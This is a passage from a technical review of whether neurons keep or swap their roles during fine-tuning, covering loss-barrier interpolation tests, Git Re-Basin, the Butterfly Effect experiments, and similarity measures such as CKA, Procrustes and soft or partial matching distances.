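Nobody appears to have repeated the shuffling calibration either, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the underlying idea differently in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*. They freeze the same randomly chosen weights in every copy of a network instead of adding a signal. Different neurons have different frozen weights, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. In federated learning, the server chooses a new set of weights to freeze in each round.

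With very unevenly divided data, this raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 57.5% with plain averaging to 62.2%. ResNet20 improved only from 50.9% to 51.4% on the same data. The benefit disappeared when the frozen set stayed the same in every round. With moderately uneven data, the small network scored 64.8% with plain averaging, 65.7% with changing sets and 64.9% with a fixed set. For ResNet20, the figures were 72.0%, 72.4% and 71.3%.

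The permanent tie worked less well than changing the set each round, which suggests that tying neurons to their places isn't all that matters. A fixed set also leaves some weights untrained, whereas changing it each round lets all the neurons train evenly, as Li, Li and colleagues point out.

Freezing also keeps the copies closer together, whatever the order of their neurons, because the frozen weights are identical in all copies. For two randomly drawn networks that share a fraction ρ of their first-layer weights, the paper's theorem bounds how far the averaged network's output can be from the average of their outputs. The bound is proportional to √(1 − ρ) and does not depend on permutations. Freezing 40% of the weights reduces it by about 23% because fewer weights differ.

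Another test of the method used fine-tuning, with two copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 that learned CIFAR-10 from differently ordered batches. Averaging the copies' weights gave 11.9% accuracy after normal training and 54.9% with shared frozen weights, although the individual copies had mean accuracies of only 65.3% and 69.1%, respectively.

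## Interpolation tests on networks trained from a shared starting point

Averaging the weights of two networks index by index works only if neurons at the same index have compatible roles. Averaging can therefore test for reordering without matching any neurons. If fine-tuning moved many neurons to new positions, the average of two fine-tuned networks should perform badly.

The two-neuron ReLU network from the beginning shows why. Its hidden neurons compute f(x₁ − x₂) and f(x₁ + x₂), with outgoing weights 2 and 1. A copy with the neurons swapped computes the same function. But averaging their weights gives both neurons the incoming weights (1, 0) and the outgoing weight 1.5, so the averaged network computes 3f(x₁) and ignores x₂. Both original networks output 5 for the input (2, 1) and 7 for (2, −1), while the averaged network outputs 6 for both inputs.

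### Loss barriers

Let L be the loss, and let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks. The loss barrier between them is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ].

The first term is the loss of a network on the straight line between the two, and the other terms subtract the loss found by interpolating between the endpoints' losses. In the example, suppose the correct outputs are 5 and 7 and L is the mean squared error. Both endpoints then have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1, the highest on the line, so the barrier is 1.

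Ainsworth and colleagues instead subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses. The choice hardly matters when the two networks perform equally well, but it does when one was fine-tuned from the other. If the pre-trained network has a loss of 2.0 on the new task, the fine-tuned network has a loss of 0.2, and the loss falls linearly between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 0. Subtracting the average gives 0.9, even though the loss never rises along the path.

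### What a low barrier can miss

A little algebra shows which changes interpolation detects. Suppose the hidden activations of the averaged network are already the averages of the two networks' activations, h^A and h^B, and the outgoing weights are v^A and v^B. The average of the two outputs then differs from the output of the averaged network by

¼ Σ_k (v_k^A − v_k^B)(h_k^A − h_k^B).

For the input (2, 1), this is ¼[(2 − 1)(1 − 3) + (1 − 2)(3 − 1)] = −1, which is the difference between 5 and 6.

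Each term multiplies a difference in outgoing weight by a difference in activation. Swapping two dissimilar neurons makes both differences large. But if two neurons have nearly the same activations, swapping them has little effect, so the test misses exchanges among near-duplicates. It can also miss a complete change of role if the neuron's outgoing weights stay the same, because its term is then zero however much its activations change. Terms of opposite sign can also cancel across a wide layer.

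Low barriers don't guarantee that two networks make the same predictions, either. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) trained sets of five ResNet-20 networks that branched off from a shared, partly trained checkpoint. Averaging the five networks' weights in random proportions changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Combining predictions helps only when networks make different mistakes, yet on CIFAR-100 combining the five networks' predictions gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for a typical network trained on its own.

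*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that very wide, independently trained networks can have a low barrier between them without any reordering of neurons. A low barrier is therefore better evidence of matching indices in networks of ordinary width, where independent training reliably produces barriers.

A high barrier can occur even when every neuron is matched correctly. According to *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, the interpolated network can perform poorly after alignment because its activations vary too little. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average of their activations has only 75% of that variance. Later layers then receive weaker signals than they were trained on.

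### Networks trained from different random starts

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks found by ordinary training would have no barrier between them once their neurons were in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues published the best-known test, Git Re-Basin, in 2022. They trained pairs of networks independently, reordered the neurons of one to match the other, and interpolated. The barrier disappeared for small networks on MNIST and for sufficiently wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, though thinner networks kept one. On ImageNet it fell by 67%.

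Git Re-Basin tested three ways to find the neuron order: matching activations, matching weights, and searching for a permutation that directly lowered the loss of the averaged network. The direct search worked best but took by far the most computation. The other two performed about equally well, and weight matching ran in seconds to minutes.

Later results were more mixed. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* reports that activation matching removed the barriers between wide fully connected networks, but a clear barrier remained between most convolutional ones. Higher learning rates made this barrier larger. When Lion and colleagues averaged five ResNet-20 networks trained independently on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 71.7 percentage points. Aligning all five to one reference network before averaging reduced the drop to 25.8 points, and aligning them jointly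 reduced it to 14.6. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, even joint alignment only reduced the drop from 53.8 to 44.5 points.

Neuron order therefore accounts for much, but often not all, of the barrier between independently trained networks. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) invokes permutation for networks with different initializations and treats networks that start from a shared checkpoint separately.

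### Image models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They found essentially no performance barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same weights on the same task, and some networks on the line between them performed slightly better than either endpoint. Barriers did appear between networks trained from scratch, even when both runs began with the same random weights. The shared starting point evidently has to come from far enough into training.

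These tests compare two networks fine-tuned from the same parent, so they cannot detect a change that both networks make. Neyshabur and colleagues' other measurements suggest that shared changes were substantial. On chest X-rays, a fine-tuned network was 237 units from its parent in weight space, and two fine-tuned networks were 200 units from each other. If both had moved that far from the parent in unrelated directions, they would be about 336 units apart.

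The same pattern appears in the representations. Neyshabur and colleagues compared them with CKA, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Higher values mean greater similarity:

| Part of ResNet-50, chest X-rays | Fine-tuned and pre-trained | Two fine-tuned networks |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Stage 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Stage 2 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Stage 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
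| Stage 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At every depth, the two children resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Pure reordering would leave CKA at 1, so the low parent–child values must have another cause, such as neurons taking on new roles or mixing old ones. A transport plan between parent and child could easily put much of its mass off the diagonal, even though averaging the two children's weights works well.

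### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Language models are the main exception. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, a transformer language model, that started from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of the classification layer. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, some pairs of runs had large barriers between them.

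The networks fell into clusters, with low barriers within a cluster and high ones between clusters. The clusters behaved differently on designed test sentences. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a network that only checks for shared words may predict that it does. Networks that relied on this shortcut had low barriers between them, but high barriers to networks that used sentence structure. Networks trained on a second task, recognising paraphrased questions, also formed clusters that differed in how they handled changes in word order.

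Juneja and colleagues tested reordering by applying the methods of Git Re-Basin to the neurons within each attention head. The best match they found left every neuron where it was. They conclude that the clusters are probably separate even when neuron order is taken into account, but allow that they may have missed a better permutation. Their description mentions only attention heads, so the check may not have covered the feed-forward layers. Still, the clusters' link to behaviour favours an explanation other than reordering, because reordering neurons without changing the network's function could not make it rely on shared words.

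### Averaged weights and averaged features

Loss is an indirect measure of what happens inside the averaged network. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at its activations directly. They fine-tuned networks from one checkpoint on different tasks i and j, and tested whether every layer ℓ satisfies

f^(ℓ)(αθ_i + (1 − α)θ_j) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θ_i) + (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θ_j).

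Cross-task linearity means that a layer's activations after averaging two networks' weights approximately equal the average of the two networks' activations at that layer.

The swapped ReLU network shows why several layers need testing. For the input (2, 1), the original and swapped networks have hidden activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The averaged network also produces (2, 2), so its hidden layer passes the test. The mismatch appears in the next layer, where the averaged network outputs 6 instead of 5.

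Zhou and colleagues found that the relation held closely in the last layers of small fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers, and in T5, a language model. The vectors on its two sides had almost the same direction and similar lengths. The activations of the two fine-tuned networks differed noticeably, so the relation didn't hold merely because the networks were near-copies. The relation also didn't require low loss at the midpoint. Networks trained on different tasks have very different losses on any one of those tasks, which makes the usual barrier test hard to apply.

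In ResNet-18, longer pre-training made the relation more accurate, while the length of fine-tuning mattered much less. The relation also held better when the fine-tuning data resembled the pre-training data, which fits with the higher traces on dogs, a task that overlaps with ImageNet. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference.

One of their experiments compares the fine-tuned networks with the pre-trained model more directly. They averaged the activations of two fine-tuned vision transformers at the ninth block and fed the result into the later blocks of the pre-trained model, without training a translation layer. The combined network could do both transformers' tasks. The later blocks apply their weights to activations by index, so the fine-tuned networks must have kept most of the pre-trained model's neuron order, at least at that depth.

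*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) helps explain why neurons might keep their places. It studies layers whose weights have the form F + D ⊙ W, where F and D are fixed, W is trainable and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Two neurons may both be able to compute a feature, but one may need much larger trainable weights to do so. Training favours small weights, so in every run the feature tends to go to the neuron that needs smaller ones. L2-SP fits this form if F holds the pre-trained weights and every entry of D is 1. Each feature then needs the smallest trainable weights at the neuron whose pre-trained weights are already closest to computing it.

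The theory is limited when the inputs to a layer are strongly correlated, because very different weights can then produce almost the same activations. Two neurons can therefore remain interchangeable on real data even though their weights are easy to tell apart.

### The Butterfly Effect experiments

Two ordinary training runs differ at every step, which makes it hard to tell when they separate. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed these differences. They trained a network up to a chosen time, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both on the same images in the same order, with the same random distortions and deterministic arithmetic. Without the weight change, the copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from that change.

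The experiments used two kinds of perturbation: a simulated extra training step on a random batch, and random noise in all directions. They measured the size of each relative to the network's initial random weights, and computed the barrier from the training loss at 11 evenly spaced points between the trained copies.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same perturbations had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier. Increasing the learning rate more slowly and using a wider, shallower network both helped, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at the start.

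Kwok and colleagues then tested whether the two copies had learned the same function with their neurons in a different order. They reordered one copy's neurons by weight matching and measured the barrier again, but it did not fall. When the barrier was higher, the copies' representations were also less similar according to a version of CKA, which again suggests differences that reordering cannot explain.

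An appendix reports the share of neurons that the matching left in place. In ResNet-20, this share tended to be lower when the barrier was higher, but the relationship was weak. Both may simply reflect how far apart the copies' weights had moved, since copies that were further apart also had higher barriers. This share is the weight-based counterpart of the trace, and the experiment shows that it can be misleading, because the matching moved some neurons off the diagonal but undoing those apparent moves did not make the networks more compatible.

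### Perturbing networks during fine-tuning

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment on four kinds of pre-trained network. They pre-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. They also fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-100, BERT on several language tasks, and OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Network | Barriers | Reordering test |
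|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, from scratch | Large after tiny early perturbations | Weight matching did not lower them |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | At most 0.01 after long pre-training and perturbations up to 1% | None reported |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Larger for earlier and bigger perturbations | Weight matching left every neuron in place |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Present, and sensitive to perturbation size | Weight matching left every neuron in place |
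| OLMo, fine-tuned | Larger for earlier and bigger perturbations | None reported |

ResNet-50 behaved much as Neyshabur and colleagues' results would suggest. Copies pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 ended about 40 units apart in weight space, but the barriers between them rounded to zero. The distance was nearly the same whether the perturbation was 0.001% or 1%. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pre-training was far less stable and resembled training from scratch.

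But more pre-training did not always help. On two of the language tasks, the final BERT checkpoint had the largest barriers, and later OLMo checkpoints were also less stable than earlier ones. Among the ViTs, a model with extra ImageNet training had barriers about ten times as large as a model of the same size without it. Barrier size therefore does not depend simply on whether a model handles images or language.

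The reordering tests are least informative in the cases where they would be most useful. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 had almost no barrier for a permutation to remove. For ViT and BERT, weight matching returned the original order, so the barrier could not change. Whether permutation matters for OLMo remains an open question.

### How these tests compare with the traces

The traces on ResNet-101 fell below one for foods, cars and aircraft, whereas most fine-tuned image models can be averaged well without reordering their neurons. These results are compatible because the two methods compare different things.

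The traces compare a network before and after fine-tuning, whereas loss barriers are usually measured between two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. If 30% of a layer's neurons had swapped places at random in each fine-tuned network, only about half would have kept their places in both, and that mismatch should have ruined the averaged network. The absence of a barrier therefore means either that few neurons swapped or that the swaps were largely the same in both networks.

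Testing networks on the line between the parent's weights and the child's can rule out shared swaps. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) cites an earlier finding that networks on this line can keep their accuracy on unrelated tasks while becoming much better at the new one. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) cites several studies in which such networks outperformed the fine-tuned child. Large-scale reordering between parent and child should have prevented both results. Neither result covers the ResNet-101 networks from the trace experiments, some of which may have changed more.

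Matching by weights also differs from matching by activations. Let A_i and A_j be the rows for two neurons in one network, and B_i and B_j the rows at the same indices in the other. With squared distances, swapping the two matches is cheaper only if

(A_i − A_j)·(B_i − B_j) < 0.

Matching swaps two neurons only if the vector from one to the other turns by more than 90 degrees between the networks. This holds for both weights and activations. Near-duplicate neurons can have almost equal activations but very different weights, as in the VGG-16 example. A small change can then reverse the short vector between their activations while barely turning the long vector between their weights. Activation matching would then swap the neurons, while weight matching would leave them in place.

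The most plausible reading is that fine-tuned image models usually keep their neuron order, and that low traces mainly reflect neurons taking on new roles and similar neurons being confused with each other. One result from the previous section doesn't fit this reading, because accuracy collapsed when Li, Li and colleagues averaged two fine-tuned copies of ResNet18. The copies were already inaccurate on CIFAR-10 before averaging, so one guess is that the training settings destroyed much of what pre-training had learned. Reordering the neurons before averaging would have helped test this.

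### Could a better matching method remove the barriers?

Failing to find a suitable permutation does not prove that none exists, as Ainsworth and colleagues note about their own method. ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orderings, too many to check exhaustively. Weight matching starts from the original order and improves one layer at a time, so it can stop at a solution that could be improved only by changing several layers at once. Starting from the original order also favours leaving neurons in place when the two networks are close together.

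Kwok and colleagues accept that a method that uses more computation might lower the barriers in ResNet-20, but think it unlikely. Weight matching reduces the barriers between independently trained networks even when other methods reduce them more. If two copies of one network differed mainly in the order of their neurons, weight matching should have lowered the barrier between them at least a little. The earlier tests on shuffled networks, where weight matching restored every neuron to its place, also support their view, though exact copies are easier to match.

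For transformers, permutation may also be the wrong kind of alignment. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) considers a broader range of transformations that change the weights but preserve the function. One of these might lower a barrier that no reordering of neurons can. This would show that the networks were more alike than they seemed, but if the transformation mixed neurons together, it would not show that individual neurons had swapped positions.

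## Comparing representations with and without matching neurons

Whether a comparison needs to match neurons depends on which differences it should ignore. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, treat two representations as equivalent if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. If the group contains only reorderings, two layers are equivalent when they have the same neurons in a different order. Expanding the group to all rotations and reflections means two layers can also be equivalent when each neuron in one is a mixture of several neurons in the other.

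Either choice can make sense after fine-tuning, depending on the question. A comparison can ignore rotations if it only tests whether a layer still places similar dogs close together, but it must take neuron order into account to test whether neuron 17 still responds to dogs' ears.

### Four measures

As before, A and T hold the activations of the fine-tuned and pre-trained layers, with one row per neuron. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Once each neuron's mean has been subtracted from its row, linear CKA is

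CKA(A, T) = ‖ATᵀ‖_F² / (‖AAᵀ‖_F ‖TTᵀ‖_F).

It ranges from 0 to 1. The other three measures are distances:

- orthogonal Procrustes distance: min over Q of ‖A − QT‖_F
- permutation distance: min over Π of ‖A − ΠT‖_F
- soft matching distance: √( min over P of Σ P_ij ‖A_i − T_j‖² )

Q is any orthogonal matrix (QᵀQ = I), meaning a rotation or reflection. Π is any permutation matrix. P is a transport plan in which each layer has a total mass of 1, split equally among its neurons.

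Khosla and Williams designed the soft matching distance to compare layers of different widths. If one layer contains two copies of every neuron in the other, the distance is zero, because each neuron can split its mass between its two copies. When both layers have d neurons, the soft matching distance equals the permutation distance divided by √d. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the width of the hidden layers, so the two distances differ only by this factor.

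### Why CKA needs no matching

The top of the CKA formula can also be written as a sum over pairs of inputs k and l:

‖ATᵀ‖_F² = Σ_kl (AᵀA)_kl (TᵀT)_kl.

The entry (AᵀA)_kl is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of each neuron's activations on inputs k and l. It measures how similar the layer's activations are on the two inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, so it doesn't change CKA. Applying a rotation Q to the activations doesn't change CKA either, because (QA)ᵀ(QA) = AᵀQᵀQA = AᵀA.

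For the same reason, CKA cannot show which neuron changed. It compares two tables of similarities between inputs, and each similarity is a sum over all the neurons.

CKA changes when a single neuron is rescaled. If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, multiplying the activations of one by 10 lowers the layer's CKA with the original activations from 1 to 0.71. In a ReLU network, dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by 10 would keep the output the same, so a CKA below 1 doesn't prove that the network computes a different function.

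### The ordering of the distances

The identity matrix is a permutation matrix, and every permutation matrix is orthogonal. The Procrustes distance is therefore a minimum over a set that includes all permutations, and the permutation distance is a minimum over a set that includes the identity. A minimum cannot rise when the set grows, so for layers of equal size

Procrustes distance ≤ permutation distance ≤ ‖A − T‖_F.

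The last term is the distance under identity matching, or identity distance for short.

All three distances must use the same squared cost and the same preprocessing. The ResNet-101 traces came from plans that minimised unsquared distances, and such a plan can have a higher squared cost than the identity. In the earlier cyclic-shift example, the squared cost was 10 for the shift and 4 for the identity.

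The squared identity distance measures the total change, which splits into three parts. Reordering neurons explains the difference between the squared identity and permutation distances. Rotation explains the further difference between the squared permutation and Procrustes distances, and the squared Procrustes distance is the change that remains. The table shows this split for the invented examples from earlier sections. The distances use unmodified activations, while CKA subtracts the means.

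| Change | Identity, squared | Permutation, squared | Procrustes, squared | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True swap | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap between near-duplicates | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New roles, equal strength | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Mixing by 45 degrees | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Three neurons, two swapped, all slightly changed | 47.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 |

In the mixing case, rotation explains all of the change and permutation explains none. When neurons take on new roles, neither explains the change. In the three-neuron layer, permutation explains 44 of the 47 units of change (94%), so it matters there.

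The size of the change matters as well as the share that reordering explains. For the near-duplicates, reordering explains all of the change, but the change totals only 0.02, about 1% of the layer's summed squared activations, so ignoring permutation would do little harm.

### Using the gaps on real layers

The gap between permutation and Procrustes will almost never be zero. For two neurons, some rotation fits better than the identity whenever A₁·T₂ differs from A₂·T₁, and in real data they will nearly always differ a little. A rotation of 2,048 neurons also has about 2.1 million free parameters, so the overfitting that Pospisil and colleagues found is a risk even with 3,000 images.

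A sensible precaution is to choose Π and Q on some of the images and measure the distances on the rest. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, do this for their fitted measures, averaging over five splits. The ordering above no longer has to hold on the held-out images, so the fitted permutation can do worse than the identity there. If it does, the reordering was probably noise.

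Scaling every neuron to the same variance is reasonable when the question is about single neurons, but it can make a pure rotation look like a larger change, because the result depends on whether the rotation or the rescaling comes first.

No published study appears to report all three distances for a network before and after fine-tuning. Computing them would take little extra work for anyone who has already computed a trace.

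### What CKA shows about fine-tuning

Several studies have used CKA to compare networks before and after fine-tuning, including Neyshabur and colleagues' work on chest X-rays. Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, varied the new task more systematically. They trained a small network with four convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images, using five random seeds. Some runs used new CIFAR-10 images with correct labels. In others, they shifted the labels so that each class took another's label, or made the labels partly or completely random. They also fine-tuned on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

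Fine-tuning on correct labels hardly changed the early layers. Random labels changed them most, and the shifted labels and SVHN fell in between. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the representations were closer to those of the untrained network than to those of the pre-trained one. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the network unlearned structure that was no use for memorising random labels. Reordering neurons cannot explain these results because it does not affect CKA.

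Permuting the output neurons would have solved the task with shifted labels. If class 3 becomes class 4, and so on, moving each output neuron's incoming weights to the next index gives the correct new labels without changing any earlier layer. But the early layers changed more than they did with correct labels, so fine-tuning did more than reorder the output neurons.

Scores from different layers are harder to compare. Goerttler and Obermayer found that early layers also change less than later ones when a network trains from scratch, so a small change in an early layer isn't specific to fine-tuning. In a later paper, *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* (2024), they argue against using differences between layers' scores to judge which layers matter. They recommend comparing a layer's score with its scores on similar problems, such as versions of the same dataset with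 increasingly random labels. They also report that smaller networks tend to unlearn pre-trained knowledge when the new data lack meaningful structure, while larger ones still use it.

The same caution seems to apply to traces. Layers differ in width and in how many near-duplicate neurons they contain, so a trace of 0.8 in one layer may reflect more role change than 0.7 in another. The contrast between Dogs120 and Cars196 at the same layer is better evidence of role change than the decline in trace from one layer to the next.

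CKA is most convenient when no natural pairing of neurons exists. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) uses it to compare different layers of the same language model across twelve language tasks. In most fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the early layers formed one cluster and the later layers another, and many of the later layers could be removed with little loss of performance. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) reports that fine-tuning changed the top layers of BERT and XLNet most. Neither result depends on whether individual neurons kept their roles.

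### Do individual neurons matter?

There would be little reason to track single neurons if rotating a layer were as harmless as reordering it. Khosla and Williams tested the effect of rotation on pairs of separately trained networks. They drew a random rotation Q and applied a growing fraction of it, Q^α, to one network's activations, with α running from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). At each step, they found the soft matching between the two networks that gave the highest average correlation. Unlike CKA, which rotation does not affect, this correlation can change as α grows.

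The correlation fell gradually as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers of ResNet20 networks that differed only in their random seed. The same happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The original neurons of one network therefore resemble those of another more than random mixtures of its neurons do. Researchers call such preferred directions privileged axes.

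Many of the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer detect edges. After a random rotation mixes the filters together, they span the same space, but hardly any look like edge detectors. CKA and Procrustes distance score the original and rotated sets as identical.

In a follow-up, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. They also reported that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

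These tests show that the original axes match better than random ones, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found soft matching too strict for comparing AlexNet models trained from different seeds. Soft matching predicted one network's activations poorly from another's and was worse at identifying which layers corresponded. The networks' activations were close to linearly related before the activation function but less so after it. Their best method undid the activation function, fitted a linear map and applied the activation function again. The two findings are compatible if some neurons have close counterparts in the other network while others correspond only to mixtures of neurons.

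### Where privileged axes come from

Single neurons have distinct roles largely because of the nonlinear activation function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this in *Contravariance Theory*. If linear maps (with an added constant) relate two networks' values before the activation function in two adjacent layers, then every neuron the task uses in the first of these layers has a one-to-one partner in the other network, up to scale in the ReLU case. A ReLU neuron counts as used if the inputs push it both above and below zero and its output reaches the next layer.

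In the 45-degree mixing example, the original neurons receive z₁ and z₂. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, so their kinks lie along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. After the mixing, one kink lies along z₁ + z₂ = 0 instead. These kinks carry over to the next layer, and no linear map can move them. So although a rotation relates the two networks before the ReLU, no linear map relates them in the next layer.

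The theorem also gives a minimum share of matched neurons. If a layer has 100 neurons and every solution to the task uses at least 60 of them, at least 60% must match. Large pre-trained networks probably have many neurons to spare, so this minimum may be low. The condition on both layers is also a strong one for fine-tuning, since the original and fine-tuned networks have been trained for different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi give approximate versions for networks that only nearly satisfy the conditions.

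In the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that its blocks read from and add to, there is no activation function to fix the axes. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* cites earlier evidence that this stream has no privileged axes and tests vision transformers with and without an allowance for rotation. The scores are correlations between real and reconstructed activations on held-out images:

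| Models compared | Neuron matching only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small and DINOv2 Large | 0.353 | 0.778 |
| ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Large | 0.588 | 0.850 |
| ViT-MAE Huge and DINOv2 Giant | 0.317 | 0.614 |

Rotation made some of the simpler layer-by-layer comparisons worse, so its extra freedom alone doesn't explain the gain. For ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Large, the layer-by-layer score fell from 0.624 to 0.283. In layers like these, a permutation distance between separately trained models is a poor measure of how much information they share. Fine-tuned copies start with the same axes, so comparing them index by index is more reasonable.

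A comparison of whole networks may not need privileged axes, even where they exist. Matching neurons gave no advantage when Wu and colleagues tested how well similarity measures separated families of vision models with different architectures or training methods. They compared 35 models and scored each measure by d′, the difference between average similarity within and between families, divided by the typical spread. Soft matching scored 3.59. CKA and representational similarity analysis, which compare similarities between inputs and need no neuron matching, scored 3.91 and 3.95.

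### Leaving some neurons unmatched

Permutation and soft matching distances both require every neuron to have a match. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) remove this requirement in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. They fix a total mass s between 0 and 1 and find the transport plan that moves only that much mass with the least total mismatch. Each row and column of the plan may then sum to less than its full mass, so the worst matches can be left out.

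In one simulation, a reference layer had 100 neurons. Model A contained counterparts of all 100, plus 60 neurons of pure noise. Model B had 100 neurons, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference layer. Partial matching correctly scored A higher, at 0.715 compared with 0.645 for B. Ordinary soft matching scored A lower, at 0.339 compared with 0.415 for B, because it also had to match A's noise neurons.

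Kapoor and colleagues then compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. For each neuron, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. The images were nearly identical for the best-matched pairs and clearly different for the worst-matched pairs. A random rotation reduced the alignment in every convolutional layer, even among the best-matched neurons.

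Partial matching could distinguish neurons that swapped roles during fine-tuning from neurons that took on new ones. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, 60 might keep their roles, 10 might swap roles in pairs, and 30 might take on new roles. Ordinary matching could give any trace from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on how it matches the 30 neurons with new roles. With s = 0.70, an ideal partial plan would have 0.60 on the diagonal and 0.10 off it, and would leave the other 0.30 unmatched.

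The difficulty is choosing s. Kapoor and colleagues plot the transport cost against the unmatched share and look for a sharp bend. In a test where two layers of 120 and 190 neurons shared 100 signal neurons, this gave s = 0.47, a little below the 0.53 that the true matches could fill. They warn that the method fails when the curve is smooth. Fine-tuning may well produce a smooth curve, since neurons can change by any amount and needn't divide into old and new. In that case, reporting the diagonal share over a range of s would be better than picking one value.

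### Matching across layers

The multi-level method mentioned earlier matches whole layers as well as neurons. Between the language models Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, its reconstructions had a correlation of 0.558 with the real activations, compared with 0.505 when each layer was matched to its best partner independently. An extension also matched checkpoints saved during training. For two Pythia-14M language models with different seeds, it paired 154 checkpoints in roughly chronological order.

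The method may miss some changes from fine-tuning, though, because the best layer plan is one-to-one when two networks have the same number of layers. If the roles of a tenth of a layer's neurons moved to the next layer, the plan would probably still match each layer to itself. The full table of costs between layers might still show the movement.

### When several features share neurons

Matching single neurons works best if each neuron represents one feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, features share neurons, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that when features share neurons, two networks can contain the same features but have a low matching score.

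If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its match in the other network mixes n features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, assuming the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation is 0.58 for three features and 0.71 for two, and the two-feature value is the same as the similarity in the 45-degree mixing case.

CKA doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose one network has two neurons that represent features 1 + 2 and 3 + 4, and the other has two that represent 2 + 3 and 4 + 1. Each neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.5 with each neuron in the other. With each neuron scaled to length 1, the squared identity, permutation and Procrustes distances are all 2, and CKA is 0.5. Under the gap test, this would count as a change that neither reordering nor rotation explains, even though all four features are still present.

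Longon and colleagues tried to separate the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They began with small models that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Models with different seeds arranged the shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a match above 0.5. Matching the autoencoders' features instead of neurons greatly raised the score for models with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-neuron models had few features in common.

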